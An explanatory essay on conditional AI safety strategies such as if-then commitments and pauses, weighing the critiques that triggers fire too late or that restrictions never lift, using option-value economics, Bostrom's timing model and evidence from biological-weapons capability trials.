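# Conditional AI safety strategies and their two critics: indefinite deferral and the regulatory ratchet

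## What a conditional safety strategy is, and what its two critics say

A conditional AI safety strategy is a plan that ties a costly safety action to a stated condition, instead of taking the action now or ruling it out. The action might be a delay before a company releases a model, tighter security around it, or a halt to training. The condition is usually evidence that an AI system can do something dangerous, such as help an amateur make a biological weapon. The observation that should set off the action is called the trigger. Since 2023, several leading AI companies have voluntarily adopted such plans, some governments have begun to require companies to publish theirs, and researchers have proposed pauses in AI development on the same principle.

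Some critics of conditional safety strategies expect the trigger to come too late, or never. Others expect the restriction that follows to stay in place after the reason for it is gone.

The case for a conditional strategy starts from the fact that nobody yet knows whether we are in an easy world, where advanced AI turns out safe with ordinary care, or a hard world, where it is dangerous without strong restrictions. A government ban on training models above a certain size may prevent a disaster in a hard world, but in an easy world it would prevent nothing and people would lose whatever those models would have added to medicine or science. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026), a review written with guidance from over 100 experts, describes the result for governments as an "evidence dilemma", in which acting too early may entrench measures that do not work, while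 waiting for conclusive data may leave society exposed to serious harm.

Conditional commitments also make political agreement easier, because people who disagree about whether or when a dangerous capability will appear need to agree only on what should happen if it does. Holden Karnofsky, who helped to develop the idea of such commitments in 2023, made this argument in a 2024 paper for the Carnegie Endowment, an American foreign-policy research institute. People who think the capability is imminent can support a commitment because they expect it to bring safeguards soon, while those who think it is decades away, or impossible, can do so because they expect the commitment to require little more than some testing.

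### The parts of an if-then commitment

The most common form of conditional strategy is the if-then commitment, a promise to have safeguards Y in place if a model has capability X, and to delay if they are not. In his Carnegie Endowment paper, Karnofsky works through one example at length, a model that could stand in for an expert adviser on chemical or biological weapons. The biological half of that example alone shows every part of the design.

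A capability evaluation tests whether a model can do something dangerous. For biological weapons, the ideal evaluation would give determined people with no relevant expertise some basic equipment and the model, ask them to make and release a weapon, and compare them with a control group that lacked the model. Nobody can run that experiment, so evaluators approximate it. They can set laboratory tasks with a harmless stand-in for the pathogen, or have a human expert play the part of a future model over chat to learn where novices get stuck. As of 2024, they most often ask the model biology questions. These are easier than the real task, so a model that fails them probably couldn't help someone make a weapon, but passing them is only weak evidence that it could.

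That weakness has since become a practical problem. Anthropic (2026) reported that its Claude models now pass most of the quick biology tests, so it can no longer argue strongly that the risk is low, but the tests cannot show that the risk is high either. Anthropic calls this the "zone of ambiguity".

A conditional safety strategy needs a **threshold** for how much capability is too much. Karnofsky describes a user with a college education, no deep expertise, and perhaps $50,000 and six months. A model crosses his threshold if it gives this person a substantial chance of success, for instance above 10 percent, with a weapon that is "catastrophically damaging". He leaves that phrase open but offers the toll of Covid-19 as a reference point. The corresponding threshold in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) has no number and covers systems that can "significantly help"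 people with basic technical backgrounds, such as an undergraduate science degree, to obtain and use weapons with serious potential for catastrophe.

Developers can also set the threshold below the level they consider dangerous, because a tester may miss an ability that a better prompt would reveal, and training continues between tests. Anthropic's original policy called for a new test whenever effective compute (training computation, adjusted for better methods) had grown fourfold, and aimed for a safety buffer of sixfold growth.

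Under a voluntary policy, the company that wants to release the model also runs the tests and judges the results. Early policies called for reports to the board and outside audits, but Karnofsky thought the approach would probably depend on qualified external auditors and regulation in the long run. Anthropic's current policy calls for outside review of its risk reports in certain circumstances, but in February 2026 the company said its models did not yet require it. The following month, Anthropic announced broader channels for employees to report suspected breaches.

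If the model crosses the threshold, the developer may deploy it only with safeguards that would reliably stop a determined user from getting weapons advice. It must also store the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained system, where terrorists are highly unlikely to get them. A developer that cannot do both should neither deploy the model nor keep it, which in practice probably means pausing development when the warning signs appear. Developers often define the required safeguards as vaguely as the threshold. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave Amazon's framework no credit for quantitative containment targets, because Amazon had described its security goal only in words.

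The **release condition** is the stated evidence on which a restriction must be lifted, and designers leave it out more easily than any other part. Karnofsky's example has one for the pause, which ends when the safeguards are ready, but none for the safeguards themselves. Anthropic likewise promises to keep its biological-weapons protections "equally or more robust" over time. Karnofsky notes that the danger depends partly on facts outside AI, and that strict enough controls on materials and DNA synthesis might make such weapons infeasible even for someone with expert advice. A company could name outside verification of those controls as grounds for relaxing its filters.

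Karnofsky suggests that early voluntary commitments contain an escape clause, which lets a developer stop complying if a rival that ignores such commitments is close to building more capable models. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, drafted a demanding version that would require the developer to tell its employees, its board and state authorities that its work was no longer safe. Even so, an escape clause lets a company under pressure abandon its promise when keeping it is hardest. An early critique, *Responsible Scaling Policies Are Risk Management Done Wrong*, listed a "white knight clause that kills commitments" among the worst failures of company policies. Companies can also rewrite their policies. Anthropic's changelog lists nine versions between September 2023 and July 2026, including a February 2026 revision that separated what the company would do alone from what it recommended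 for the whole industry.

### Company policies, laws and pauses

These designs are most developed in company safety policies. According to Bengio and colleagues, 12 companies published or updated such policies in 2025. The policies share a form but differ a good deal in content. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) shows this with two models from April 2026. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed a cyberattack test called TLO in 2 of 10 attempts. OpenAI classified the model as "High" risk under its policy, added safeguards and set up a trusted access program. Anthropic's Mythos Preview completed the same test in 6 of 10 attempts, but this triggered no protocol in Anthropic's policy because the policy had no threshold for cyber capability. A company can still take precautions against dangers that its policy's triggers don't cover, but the triggers don't commit it to doing so.

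Laws tend to use cruder conditions. A compute threshold is an amount of computation used to train a model, counted in FLOP (arithmetic operations), above which certain duties apply. Regulators can check it without having to agree on what the model can do, but computation is a poor proxy for danger. Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, defend such thresholds anyway, at least until governments can evaluate models well themselves. Much of their defense relies on a distinction between substantive regulation, which limits what developers may do with their systems, and process regulation, which limits how they go about it. A badly placed threshold creates some needless paperwork if it only makes a harmless company register its model, but does far more damage if it determines whether the company may deploy the model at all.

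Pause proposals apply the same logic to AI development as a whole. *Pause For Thought*, a 2023 essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, sorted the positions in a debate among people who all considered AI dangerous. One was a "surgical" pause, which would start on the condition that dangerous AI was about to arrive. Safety researchers would then have the most advanced models to study, and the pause would last about as long as the leading developers' head start over less careful rivals. Another was a "regulatory" pause, which would start earlier and end on the condition that governments had a working agency to inspect new models.

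The same essay describes the alternatives with which people confuse conditional plans:

- **Acting now.** A total stop begins at once and waits for no further evidence of danger.
- **Never acting.** Opponents of any pause prefer the current pace, either because they think safety research is going well or because they expect a pause to backfire.
- **Acting by the calendar.** An open letter in 2023 asked companies to pause for six months. A pause like that ends on its date whether or not anyone has learned anything.

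The *International AI Safety Report* (2025), the first edition of the review by Bengio and colleagues, distinguished conditional frameworks that require safeguards when new evidence of risk appears from those that require developers to show evidence of safety before release. When the evidence is ambiguous, as it now is for biological weapons, a developer may go ahead under the first kind of framework but must hold back under the second. In practice, companies have blurred this distinction. In 2025, several released models with extra safeguards because their tests could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons, which is a lower threshold than finding that they would.

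### The deferral critique and the ratchet critique

The deferral critique is the claim that waiting for trigger evidence lets necessary action be put off until it no longer helps. Its best statement is by Casper and colleagues, although their target is the broader demand for "evidence-based" AI regulation and not if-then commitments as such. They point to tobacco, acid rain, the ozone layer and climate change, where industries called for more research long after action was due. Applied to triggers, the argument runs:

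1. Convincing evidence of a dangerous capability may not exist until a dangerous system does.
2. Safeguards, laws and enforcement take time to put in place, so a trigger that fires at the last moment fires too late.
3. The companies that would bear the cost of acting produce much of the evidence and can always ask for more of it.
4. Some of the harms at stake are so large, or so hard to reverse, that late action cannot make up for them.
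5. So a promise to act on evidence can work, in a hard world, like a decision not to act.

Even Karnofsky (2024), a leading advocate of if-then commitments, accepts something close to the opening premise. He writes in *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency* that well-grounded answers about weapons risk may not be possible until systems that clearly pose that risk exist. (He discloses there that he is married to Anthropic's president and has financial exposure to Anthropic and OpenAI.) He proposes adopting rough commitments early and revising them often. This helps when evidence is slow to arrive, but it does much less to address companies' influence over the evidence, since the companies would also be doing the revising.

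The ratchet critique is the claim that triggered restrictions persist or expand after the reason for them has gone. People who hold it need not think AI harmless; several participants in the 2023 debate took the danger seriously and still feared a pause that nobody could end, among them Matthew Barnett, who argued that a planned short pause might drag on indefinitely. The argument runs:

1. Some triggers will fire in an easy world, because designers set them cautiously and the tests are uncertain.
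2. Lifting a restriction takes a new decision, and whoever makes it risks the blame for any later accident.
3. The restriction itself holds back the evidence for lifting it, since nobody can observe the safe operation of systems that nobody was allowed to build.
4. Once an agency and a threshold exist, extending them is easier than creating them was.
5. The lost benefits are large and keep accumulating.
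6. So anyone weighing a conditional restriction should count its cost as though it might be permanent.

Karnofsky, though from the other camp, again supports the ratchet critic. He observes that every change to legislation requires a new political fight, and that giving an agency the power to make rules is also hard to undo. This objection applies most strongly to statutes, since a company can quickly relax a voluntary policy. The deferral critic worries about exactly that flexibility.

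### Waiting and deferring, persisting and expanding

Both critiques are weaker when people apply them to the wrong cases. A company that is waiting justifiably, rather than deferring indefinitely, can say which result would make it act, is funding the work that could produce that result, and has left enough time to act afterward. In the biological case, it might run a laboratory trial with novices, publish in advance the success rate that would trigger stricter filters, and build the filters during the trial. A company that says only that more research is needed, without naming a result, has set no point at which it must stop waiting.

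Casper and colleagues make roughly this complaint about a 2024 article by Rishi Bommasani and sixteen co-authors, who proposed four milestones on the way to evidence-based policy, such as a taxonomy of risks. Casper and colleagues find the milestones too vague for anyone to know when they have been met, and existing work arguably meets some of them already. The two sides are closer than the tone suggests. Bommasani's group asked for a high standard of evidence before "highly committal" policy, and Casper and colleagues agree that limited understanding can be a legitimate reason to postpone substantive rules, but they reject postponing the reporting and testing rules that would produce the missing evidence.

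Persistence also differs from expansion. If controls on DNA synthesis closed off the route to a biological weapon and a company kept its filters unchanged, the restriction would have persisted. If the company then started blocking ordinary virology questions from students, the restriction would have expanded. Expansion can be legitimate. For example, Anthropic's policy extends its existing protections to more uses once models can help well-resourced teams create novel weapons, a separate threshold that was written down beforehand. The ratchet critic objects to expansion that nobody has to justify with a new reason.

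Defenders of regulation often argue that if light reporting rules lead to heavier ones, it will be because the reported information persuaded policymakers. Casper and colleagues make this argument while conceding that regulatory creep is real. It is a fair answer to the concern that rules expand, provided that policymakers do respond to the information. It doesn't address the concern that rules persist, because a rule with no end date and no release condition stays in force even if no one is persuaded to keep it.

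A law that restricts models above a compute threshold could have both of the faults the two critics describe. *Pause For Thought* quotes Nora Belrose, another participant in the 2023 debate, who predicted that developers would stay under such thresholds by building smaller models that use their parameters more efficiently. If one of those models turned out to be dangerous, the law would not have covered it, and officials might tighten the rules only after the harm. Meanwhile, large, harmless models would remain restricted for as long as the law required nobody to reassess them.

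## When waiting for evidence is worth its cost

A conditional strategy makes sense only if the benefits of waiting outweigh its risks. In the 1970s, economists studying decisions about wild land worked out precisely when this is the case. Whether their account also supports waiting in the case of AI depends largely on how likely a trigger is to fire too late and how likely an unneeded restriction is to become permanent.

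### The value of keeping a choice open

Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, considered a planner deciding whether to develop a natural area. The planner can develop the area later but can't restore it once it is developed. By next year, the planner will also know more about what the area is worth in either state. Waiting therefore has an extra benefit, which economists call option value, because the planner can still act on that knowledge. Henry (1974), in *Investment decisions under uncertainty*, reached the same conclusion using the example of a planned ring road around Paris that threatened public forests. He proved that planners who treat the average outcome as certain choose the irreversible option too often, even if they are indifferent to risk.

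Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, expresses option value as the difference between two expected values. The first is E[max(preserve, develop)], the average payoff when the planner expects to learn the facts by next year and then choose the better use. The second is max(E[preserve], E[develop]), the higher of the two average payoffs, which is the best the planner can expect without learning anything. The first is never smaller than the second, and the two are equal, so that waiting adds no option value, when no possible news would change the decision.

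Dixit and Pindyck applied similar reasoning to companies in a 1994 book. A firm that could build a factory today may do better to wait until it knows what its product will sell for, much as an investor can hold an option to buy a share without using it yet. Fisher showed that this theory and the environmental one are formally equivalent. Both apply only if the decision-maker learns something by waiting and remains free to act on it afterward.

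Option value is one consideration among several, and Arrow and Fisher said explicitly that an irreversible action can still be right. In *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Cyclical Investment*, Bernanke (1980) gave the rule that a firm should invest only when the cost of delaying a project exceeds the expected value of the information gained by waiting.

### Irreversibility on both sides

Both critics of conditional strategies can use this theory to support their position. A deferral critic can argue that building or releasing a dangerous system is like developing the valley, so keeping the choice open means restricting AI now. A ratchet critic can argue that nobody will manage to undo a restriction, so keeping the choice open means waiting for the evidence before imposing one.

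Environmental economists have faced the same difficulty. A law that makes power stations install expensive filters imposes costs that society cannot recover, and pollution can do damage that society cannot repair. According to *Double Irreversibility and Environmental Policy Timing*, irreversible damage favors earlier policy, while irreversible policy costs favor later or weaker policy. The economist Charles Sims counts "political inflexibility" among the things that make a policy hard to undo, and reports that the effect of irreversible policy costs is often the larger of the two. That finding should encourage ratchet critics, but it concerns environmental policy and may not apply to a technology whose worst outcome might be human extinction. The legal article *Irreversible and Catastrophic* advises regulators to pay for an option to prevent irreversible harm later, but warns that sometimes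 every choice risks such harm.

Unlike extinction, a ban can be reversed, even decades later. But repealing it would not bring back the people who died in the meantime for lack of a medicine that AI would have produced. The principle alone therefore can't settle the question, which depends on how likely each mistake is and how much harm it would do.

### A worked example

The numbers in this invented example are chosen for easy arithmetic and are not estimates. Suppose there is a 20 percent chance (p = 0.2) of a hard world, where unrestricted AI causes a catastrophe that does 100 points of harm (L). A restriction does 5 points of harm (C) and prevents the catastrophe if it comes in time. If the world turns out to be easy and nobody ever lifts the restriction, it does another 40 points of harm (K).

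Three rates describe how well the institutions work. The lock-in rate, s, is the chance that an unneeded restriction is never lifted. The late rate, m, is the chance that in a hard world the trigger misses the danger or fires too late. The false-alarm rate, f, is the chance that the trigger fires in an easy world, here 10 percent. The expected losses are:

- Never acting: pL, which is 20.
- Acting now: C + (1 − p)sK, which is 5 + 32s.
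- Waiting for the trigger: p[mL + (1 − m)C] + (1 − p)f(C + sK), which is 1.4 + 3.2s + 19m.

| Lock-in rate (s) | Never acting | Acting now | Waiting | Waiting is cheapest while m is below |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 | 5 | 1.4 + 19m | 0.19 |
| 0.25 | 20 | 13 | 2.2 + 19m | 0.57 |
| 0.5 | 20 | 21 | 3 + 19m | 0.89 |

If half of all unneeded restrictions become permanent, waiting leads to a smaller loss than acting now when the late rate is below about 0.95, and a smaller loss than never acting when it is below about 0.89. Waiting would therefore still be the best of the three plans if the trigger failed in four out of five hard worlds. But if society could reliably lift every unneeded restriction, the loss from acting now would be only 5, and waiting would be better only if the late rate were below about 0.19.

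Waiting is therefore attractive largely because of the fear of lock-in. Lock-in adds 32s to the cost of acting now but only 3.2s to the cost of waiting, because the waiting plan imposes the restriction in an easy world only one time in ten. A ratchet critic who finds a dependable way to end unneeded restrictions also strengthens the case for restricting early. A deferral critic who wants early action should care a great deal about how restrictions end, since an early restriction is much easier to justify if people trust that it will be lifted if it proves unnecessary.

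The same numbers help determine how sensitive a trigger should be. Suppose designers could catch more real dangers by accepting a false-alarm rate of 20 percent instead of 10. With a lock-in rate of 0.5, the extra false alarms lose 2 points, so the change is worthwhile only if it lowers the late rate by more than about 10 percentage points. With no lock-in, they lose 0.4 points, and the late rate needs to fall by just over 2 percentage points. A cautious trigger, like the one several companies applied to biological weapons in 2025, does little harm if the safeguards are easy to remove.

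Whether to wait depends heavily on L, the size of the catastrophe. If L is 1,000 instead of 100 and the lock-in rate is still 0.5, waiting beats acting now only while the late rate is below about 0.09. If a permanent ban would also be ten times as bad, with K at 400, that limit rises to about 0.74. So people can agree completely on how triggers and agencies perform and still disagree about whether to wait, because they weigh the two losses differently.

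The example leaves out a good deal:

- It assumes that a timely restriction always works. Rivals abroad might ignore it, or developers might find a way around it, and then both acting now and waiting would cost more than the formulas suggest.
- It counts no cost for a permanent restriction in a hard world, although better safety methods might one day make that world's AI safe too.
- It treats acting as a single choice, when governments could begin with reporting rules and tighten them later.
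- It gives early action no effect on what people learn, though a halt might stop the research that would have shown which world we are in.
- It lets the late rate and the lock-in rate vary independently. In practice, people who expect a restriction to be permanent have every reason to demand more evidence before it starts, which would raise the late rate.

### Bostrom's timing model

The invented example leaves open how long to wait. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026) considers that question for superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. He compares the choice to that of a patient with severe heart disease who is considering a risky operation. Surgery might kill the patient at once, but the disease will eventually be fatal if untreated, and a better surgeon may become available if the patient survives long enough.

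The model is person-affecting, meaning it counts only the interests of people alive now. Bostrom assumes that they have 40 years left on average without superintelligence, and that medicine after a successful launch would raise this to 1,400 years. If the only choice is between launching now and never launching, launching increases their life expectancy as long as the chance that it kills everyone is below 97 percent. The limit is this high almost entirely because of the 1,400-year assumption. If superintelligence added only 20 years to the average life, the limit would be 33 percent.

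Waiting becomes attractive once safety research can reduce the risk. In the basic version of the model, people have a 2.5 percent chance of dying from ordinary causes in each year of delay. Suppose a launch today carries a 20 percent risk of catastrophe and research removes a tenth of the remaining risk each year. The first year of research lowers the risk by about two percentage points, but a person also has about a 2 percent chance (2.5 percent times 80 percent) of dying that year and missing a launch that would have succeeded. These effects nearly cancel, so the best delay is only eight months. If the starting risk is 50 percent, the first year lowers it by about five points, and the best delay is 9.4 years.

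If research makes no safety progress, waiting has no benefit, and in this basic version it is best to launch immediately even at a 95 percent risk. But that result changes when Bostrom discounts future years of life by 3 percent a year. The centuries that a launch might add then count for much less, and with no safety progress, the best choice at a 50 percent risk is never to launch.

Bostrom then separates the period before AGI (artificial general intelligence, which he doesn't define precisely) from a possible pause between AGI becoming available and its full deployment. He expects safety work to go fastest just after AGI arrives, when researchers can study the real system and use it to help them. In his scenarios, risk falls at a rate of 70 percent a year for the first 0.3 years, then 25 percent a year for one year, and more slowly after that. The best pause usually lasts from a few months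 to a few years. He summarizes this approach as "swift to harbor, slow to berth," which means moving quickly to AGI and then being ready to slow down before deployment.

This supports a conditional strategy with a late trigger, but the short pause depends heavily on the assumed schedule of safety progress. Of the 44 pauses in the main scenario table of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, 32 end exactly when an assumed phase of that progress ends. The best pause would change if the burst of progress after AGI were slower or came later, and nobody has yet measured that burst.

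One variant comes closest to an actual conditional strategy, because the decision-maker doesn't know how dangerous the system is. The initial risk is equally likely to be any of seven values from 1 to 99 percent. Each time safety work cuts the risk by another 20 percent, the decision-maker runs a test, which the system fails with a probability equal to its current risk. A system with a 10 percent risk therefore passes nine times in ten, so the tests are good at exposing a very dangerous system but can't easily distinguish a 10 percent risk from a 20 percent one.

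Under these conditions, the best plan is to choose the launch date based on test results, launching soon if the system keeps passing and holding off if it keeps failing. Compared with having no tests, this lengthens the average delay in four of Bostrom's eight scenarios and shortens it in the other four. Expected welfare rises in all eight, though by less than 4 percent. In one scenario, with AGI five years away and fairly quick safety progress until then, testing doubles the average pause from 1.5 to 3 years and lowers the risk at launch from about 15 to 11.5 percent. Tests can therefore justify waiting, as a deferral critic might fear. They can also end a delay sooner, as a ratchet critic wants.

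Bostrom adds that tests are useful only if decision-makers are willing and able to act on the results. His model assumes they are. In the terms of the worked example, its decision-maker has a lock-in rate of zero and never launches under pressure from a rival. Bostrom also says that the analysis does not imply any particular policy, and he lists many ways a real pause could backfire. For example, a temporary pause might become a permanent ban.

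### Häggström's objections

In *Full speed ahead!*, the mathematician Olle Häggström finds Bostrom's paper reckless. He objects first that it counts only people now alive, which surprised him because Bostrom is known for his concern with the far future. Bostrom acknowledges this limit and leaves the wider analysis for later, but Häggström calls the acknowledgment "a kind of deniability clause" that lets Bostrom disown conclusions his readers will take as advice.

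Leaving out future generations does affect the result. Bostrom himself showed in a 2003 paper that very long delays can be best if they lower the risk of extinction and future generations count. In the worked example, counting those generations makes the catastrophe much larger. It also makes a permanent ban worse, since the ban would deprive them of whatever good superintelligence could do. Counting them therefore doesn't automatically favor a long delay, but it does favor one over a quick launch if people can be confident that the delay will end.

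Häggström also argues that the model should use people's preferences rather than their well-being. He expects that the average person, offered a life of 1,000 years in exchange for some chance of dying in an AI catastrophe in 2030, would refuse even if that chance were 1 percent. He cites no survey, so this is a guess, but Bostrom partly agrees. He writes that few people would stake their lives on a coin flip that might double the time they have left, and he includes a version of the model that assumes some aversion to risk. In that version, the best delays are longer in many cases, but still mostly short when safety research moves quickly.

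Finally, Häggström complains that the paper doesn't address consent. He thinks a solid majority of the world's population should agree before anyone builds superintelligence, and he dreads policymakers taking the paper literally. This is a serious omission from a calculation that would let some people gamble with everyone's life. But requiring such consent to end a pause is open to the ratchet critics' objection, because no existing institution could hold the vote.

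### Was 2023 too early to pause?

Bostrom's advice to hurry first and pause later depends on the time before the pause being well spent. Karnofsky made a similar claim in an online exchange with Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong. He argued that a global pause in 2023 would have been worse than a pause at roughly the point where Anthropic's original safety policy implied one. Safety researchers would have lost chances to do useful work, he wrote, and the world would have missed lessons about AI, while the risk of catastrophe would hardly have fallen.

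This is a claim about option value. Fisher and Hanemann (1985), in *Quasi-Option Value*, distinguish information that arrives whether or not anyone develops the land from information that only development can produce. For example, an oil company may have to drill exploratory wells to find out whether there is oil under the seabed. When information depends on development in this way, the usual argument for waiting no longer applies, and the case for some development becomes stronger. Karnofsky's point about 2023 has this form, since nobody can study how advanced models behave until someone has built them.

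Fisher and Hanemann would ask Karnofsky two questions. The first is whether development is the only source of the information. In their own field they thought it usually wasn't, since biologists can study a forest's plants without cutting the forest down. The second is how much development is needed, since needing a few test wells doesn't justify developing a whole oil field. For AI the answers are mixed. Researchers could have kept studying the models of 2023 during a pause, and laboratory trials with novices don't require a new model each year. But those models could not have shown the behavior of much more capable successors, and some of the most useful safety research probably depends on having those successors. Karnofsky's argument is strong against a long halt in 2023 but weaker against a slower pace, which would only have delayed the same lessons.

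Habryka accepts part of this. He did not think a short pause in the past few years would have been useful on its own, and he said that coordinating a sudden one in 2023 had never seemed feasible. He would have supported one mainly because it would have made later pauses much more likely. He thought the main purpose of regulation was to slow development step by step, through measures such as liability for harms or limits on new data centers, until the slowdown amounted to a pause.

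The disagreement is largely about how an early pause would affect a later one. Habryka thinks it would leave people better prepared to pause again. Bostrom warns that a pause that comes too early may look pointless and make people less willing to accept another. No global pause has taken place, so neither prediction has been tested directly. If Habryka is right, acting early lowers the late rate for every later trigger, a benefit the worked example leaves out, but if Bostrom is right, acting early raises that rate.

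Habryka said the ideal moment to stop would be when AI reached the level of capability he expected in early 2027. Two years earlier, he said, he would have guessed that level was more than three years away. He therefore favored stopping as soon as possible, because the world was nowhere near ready to coordinate a pause in the year that remained.

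## Why the evidence can come too late

A trigger can fire too late even when every company tests its models honestly and every official is willing to act. People need time to find out what a model can do and more time to respond, and AI keeps improving in the meantime. Habryka, for example, fears that the world could not get ready for a pause in a single year.

### How far a capability can grow before anyone acts

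Lead time is the time between reaching a trigger level and the safety action taking effect. Evaluators first have to detect the capability and confirm the result. Then managers or officials have to decide what to do, and engineers have to put the safeguards in place. The trigger prevents harm only if they finish before someone misuses the capability.

Suppose a developer tests its models every six months, takes two months to confirm a worrying result, one month to decide and nine months to build safeguards. If a model gains the capability just before a test, the lead time is 12 months. At worst, the model gains it just after a test, and waiting for the next one extends the lead time to 18 months.

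How much AI changes in 18 months depends on the measure. The best known is the 50 percent time horizon in METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a chart that the nonprofit updates as new models come out. METR measures a task's length by the time a human expert would need, and a model's horizon is the task length at which METR predicts the model will succeed half the time. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that the horizon of the leading models doubled every four months in METR's original chart.

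A quantity that doubles every d months grows by a factor of 2^(T/d) over T months. With a doubling time of four months and a lead time of 18 months, the factor is 2^4.5, or about 23. The table compares this factor with those for other lead times and for a doubling time of seven months.

| Safety action | Lead time in months | Growth if doubling takes 4 months | Growth if doubling takes 7 months |
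|---|---|---|---|
| Build safeguards after deciding | 18 | 23-fold | 6-fold |
| Install safeguards prepared beforehand, in 2 months | 11 | 7-fold | 3-fold |
| Withdraw the model immediately after deciding | 9 | 5-fold | 2.4-fold |
| Pass a law, counting only 24 months of legislation | 24 | 64-fold | 11-fold |

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), the METR paper that introduced the measure, gave the seven-month figure as the average since 2019 and noted that progress might have sped up since 2024. Delay matters much less at the slower rate, but a sixfold increase is still a lot for a trigger to allow for.

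At the faster rate, every four months saved halves the growth. Testing monthly instead of twice a year would save five months and reduce the growth from 23-fold to about 10-fold. Preparing the safeguards beforehand would alone save seven months and reduce the growth to 7-fold.

A developer that fully keeps an if-then commitment can do better still, because it withdraws the model until the safeguards are ready. It loses revenue during the nine months it takes to build them, instead of exposing the public to a dangerous model. But it can't withdraw a model whose weights have been published or stolen, and its rivals' models will keep improving in the meantime.

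Laws take the longest. During the 2024 debate over SB 1047, a California bill that would have required developers to write and follow safety plans, the AI policy newsletter Transformer argued for creating a legal framework before anyone knew which capabilities would turn out to be dangerous. It gave the example of a model crossing a tripwire and legislation taking another 24 months. At a four-month doubling time, 24 months means 64-fold growth. Adding up to eight months for detection and confirmation would raise that to as much as 256-fold, though extrapolating an exponential trend that far is unreliable.

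These factors describe a measured capability, not how dangerous a model is. METR's tasks come mostly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and each is self-contained with a clear test of success. The horizon can be far shorter in other kinds of work. METR (2026) found it 40 to 100 times shorter for tasks that require a model to operate a computer by looking at the screen.

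A model whose software horizon grows 23-fold doesn't become 23 times as dangerous. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) notes that making biological and similar weapons is prone to failure and often involves one or more bottleneck steps. A model's progress on other tasks may add little danger as long as it can't help with the step that defeats most novices. Once it can help with that step, the danger may jump even if its measured horizon has barely grown.

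The technology writer Ramez Naam goes further in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, arguing that such charts greatly overstate what AI can do in real work. He relies on data that OpenAI and Google released in 2026 about how their own staff use AI. He writes that the length of real tasks AI could complete inside OpenAI with an 80 percent success rate grew far more slowly between June and October than an extrapolation of METR's chart would predict. If the same is true of dangerous tasks, an 18-month lead time is much safer than the table suggests. But Naam's data cover research inside AI companies, and nobody has a comparable record for weapons work.

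### The zone of ambiguity

The example allowed two months to confirm a worrying result. For biological weapons, Anthropic has been trying for far longer than that.

Anthropic's policy in early 2025 required stricter protections, called AI Safety Level 3 or ASL-3, for a model that had reached the biological-weapons threshold described earlier, or that Anthropic had not yet determined was far enough below it. Claude Sonnet 3.7 was far enough below. But it had improved on proxy tasks, which stand in for parts of making a weapon, so Anthropic decided to give its next most advanced model the stricter protections whether or not it had established that the model needed them.

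That model was Claude Opus 4, which Anthropic released in May 2025. It did clearly better than Sonnet 3.7 on some of the proxy tasks, and some outside testers told Anthropic that it performed qualitatively differently from any model they had tested before. Anthropic still hadn't determined that Opus 4 needed the ASL-3 protections, but activated them because it couldn't rule out that they were needed.

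The main safeguard was a set of classifiers, separate AI models that read users' questions and Claude's answers and block a narrow range of material about biological weapons. Anthropic also put in place more than 100 security controls to protect the model's weights. One limits how fast data can leave its secure systems, so a thief would need a long time to copy such a large file and would be easier to catch. The classifiers used extra computing power and would sometimes block legitimate questions, so Anthropic offered exemptions to vetted organizations. It also said it might remove the protections if further tests showed that Opus 4 was below the threshold.

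This is a real case of shortening the lead time. Anthropic said it started early because it wanted the protections ready before it might have to use them, and because it expected to need practice at improving them. Waiting for a clear result would also have been slow. The answer matters most when a model is near a threshold, and Anthropic explained that determining a model's status takes longer the closer the model gets to one.

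Nine months later, when Anthropic revised its policy in February 2026, it still couldn't show that the risk was either low or high. It had supported a long laboratory trial but called the results ambiguous, partly because more powerful models are available by the time such studies finish.

Anthropic had hoped that reaching a threshold would give it evidence to persuade other companies and governments to act. Instead, its uncertainty left it with what it called "a weak external case" for measures across the industry. Anthropic could add filters to its own model in response to a possible risk, but that possibility did little to persuade anyone else.

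The largest public trial of this kind shows why a clear answer is hard to get. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) recruited 153 people around Boston, mostly undergraduates, with little or no laboratory experience. Between June 26 and August 22, 2025, the participants attended up to 39 four-hour sessions in a fully equipped laboratory. The researchers randomly assigned 76 of them to use the internet alone and 77 to use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, including the Claude Opus 4 series, with the safety classifiers switched off.

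Participants used a harmless virus in five tasks that together modeled the process of building a virus from its genetic sequence. They received safety training but no instruction in the methods, and they had to work out which materials to use. The staff who judged the results didn't know which group a sample came from. The main measure of success was completing the three central tasks: growing human cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus.

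Only four of the 77 people with AI (5.2 percent) and five of the 76 without it (6.6 percent) completed all three tasks. The AI group did better at growing cells (68.8 percent succeeded, against 55.3 percent), but the difference fell just short of the usual standard of statistical significance (P = 0.059). The AI group also had a higher completion rate at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps the researchers tracked. In an analysis added after the trial, Hong and colleagues combined the tasks and estimated that AI made success at a typical one about 1.4 times as likely. The 95 percent credible interval ran from 0.74 to 2.62, so AI might have somewhat reduced the chance of success or more than doubled it.

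So few people completed the central tasks that the trial had only about a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling in the odds of completion. The researchers had planned for completion rates of 18.8 percent without AI and 40.4 percent with it. A separate group of experts and skilled forecasters had predicted 12 and 27 percent.

The results give some reason to think that models in mid-2025 were below Karnofsky's threshold, which is a greater than 10 percent chance of success with a real weapon. Only about 5 percent of the AI group completed a simplified process that the researchers had divided into separate tasks. However, the participants had eight weeks, while Karnofsky's hypothetical novice has six months.

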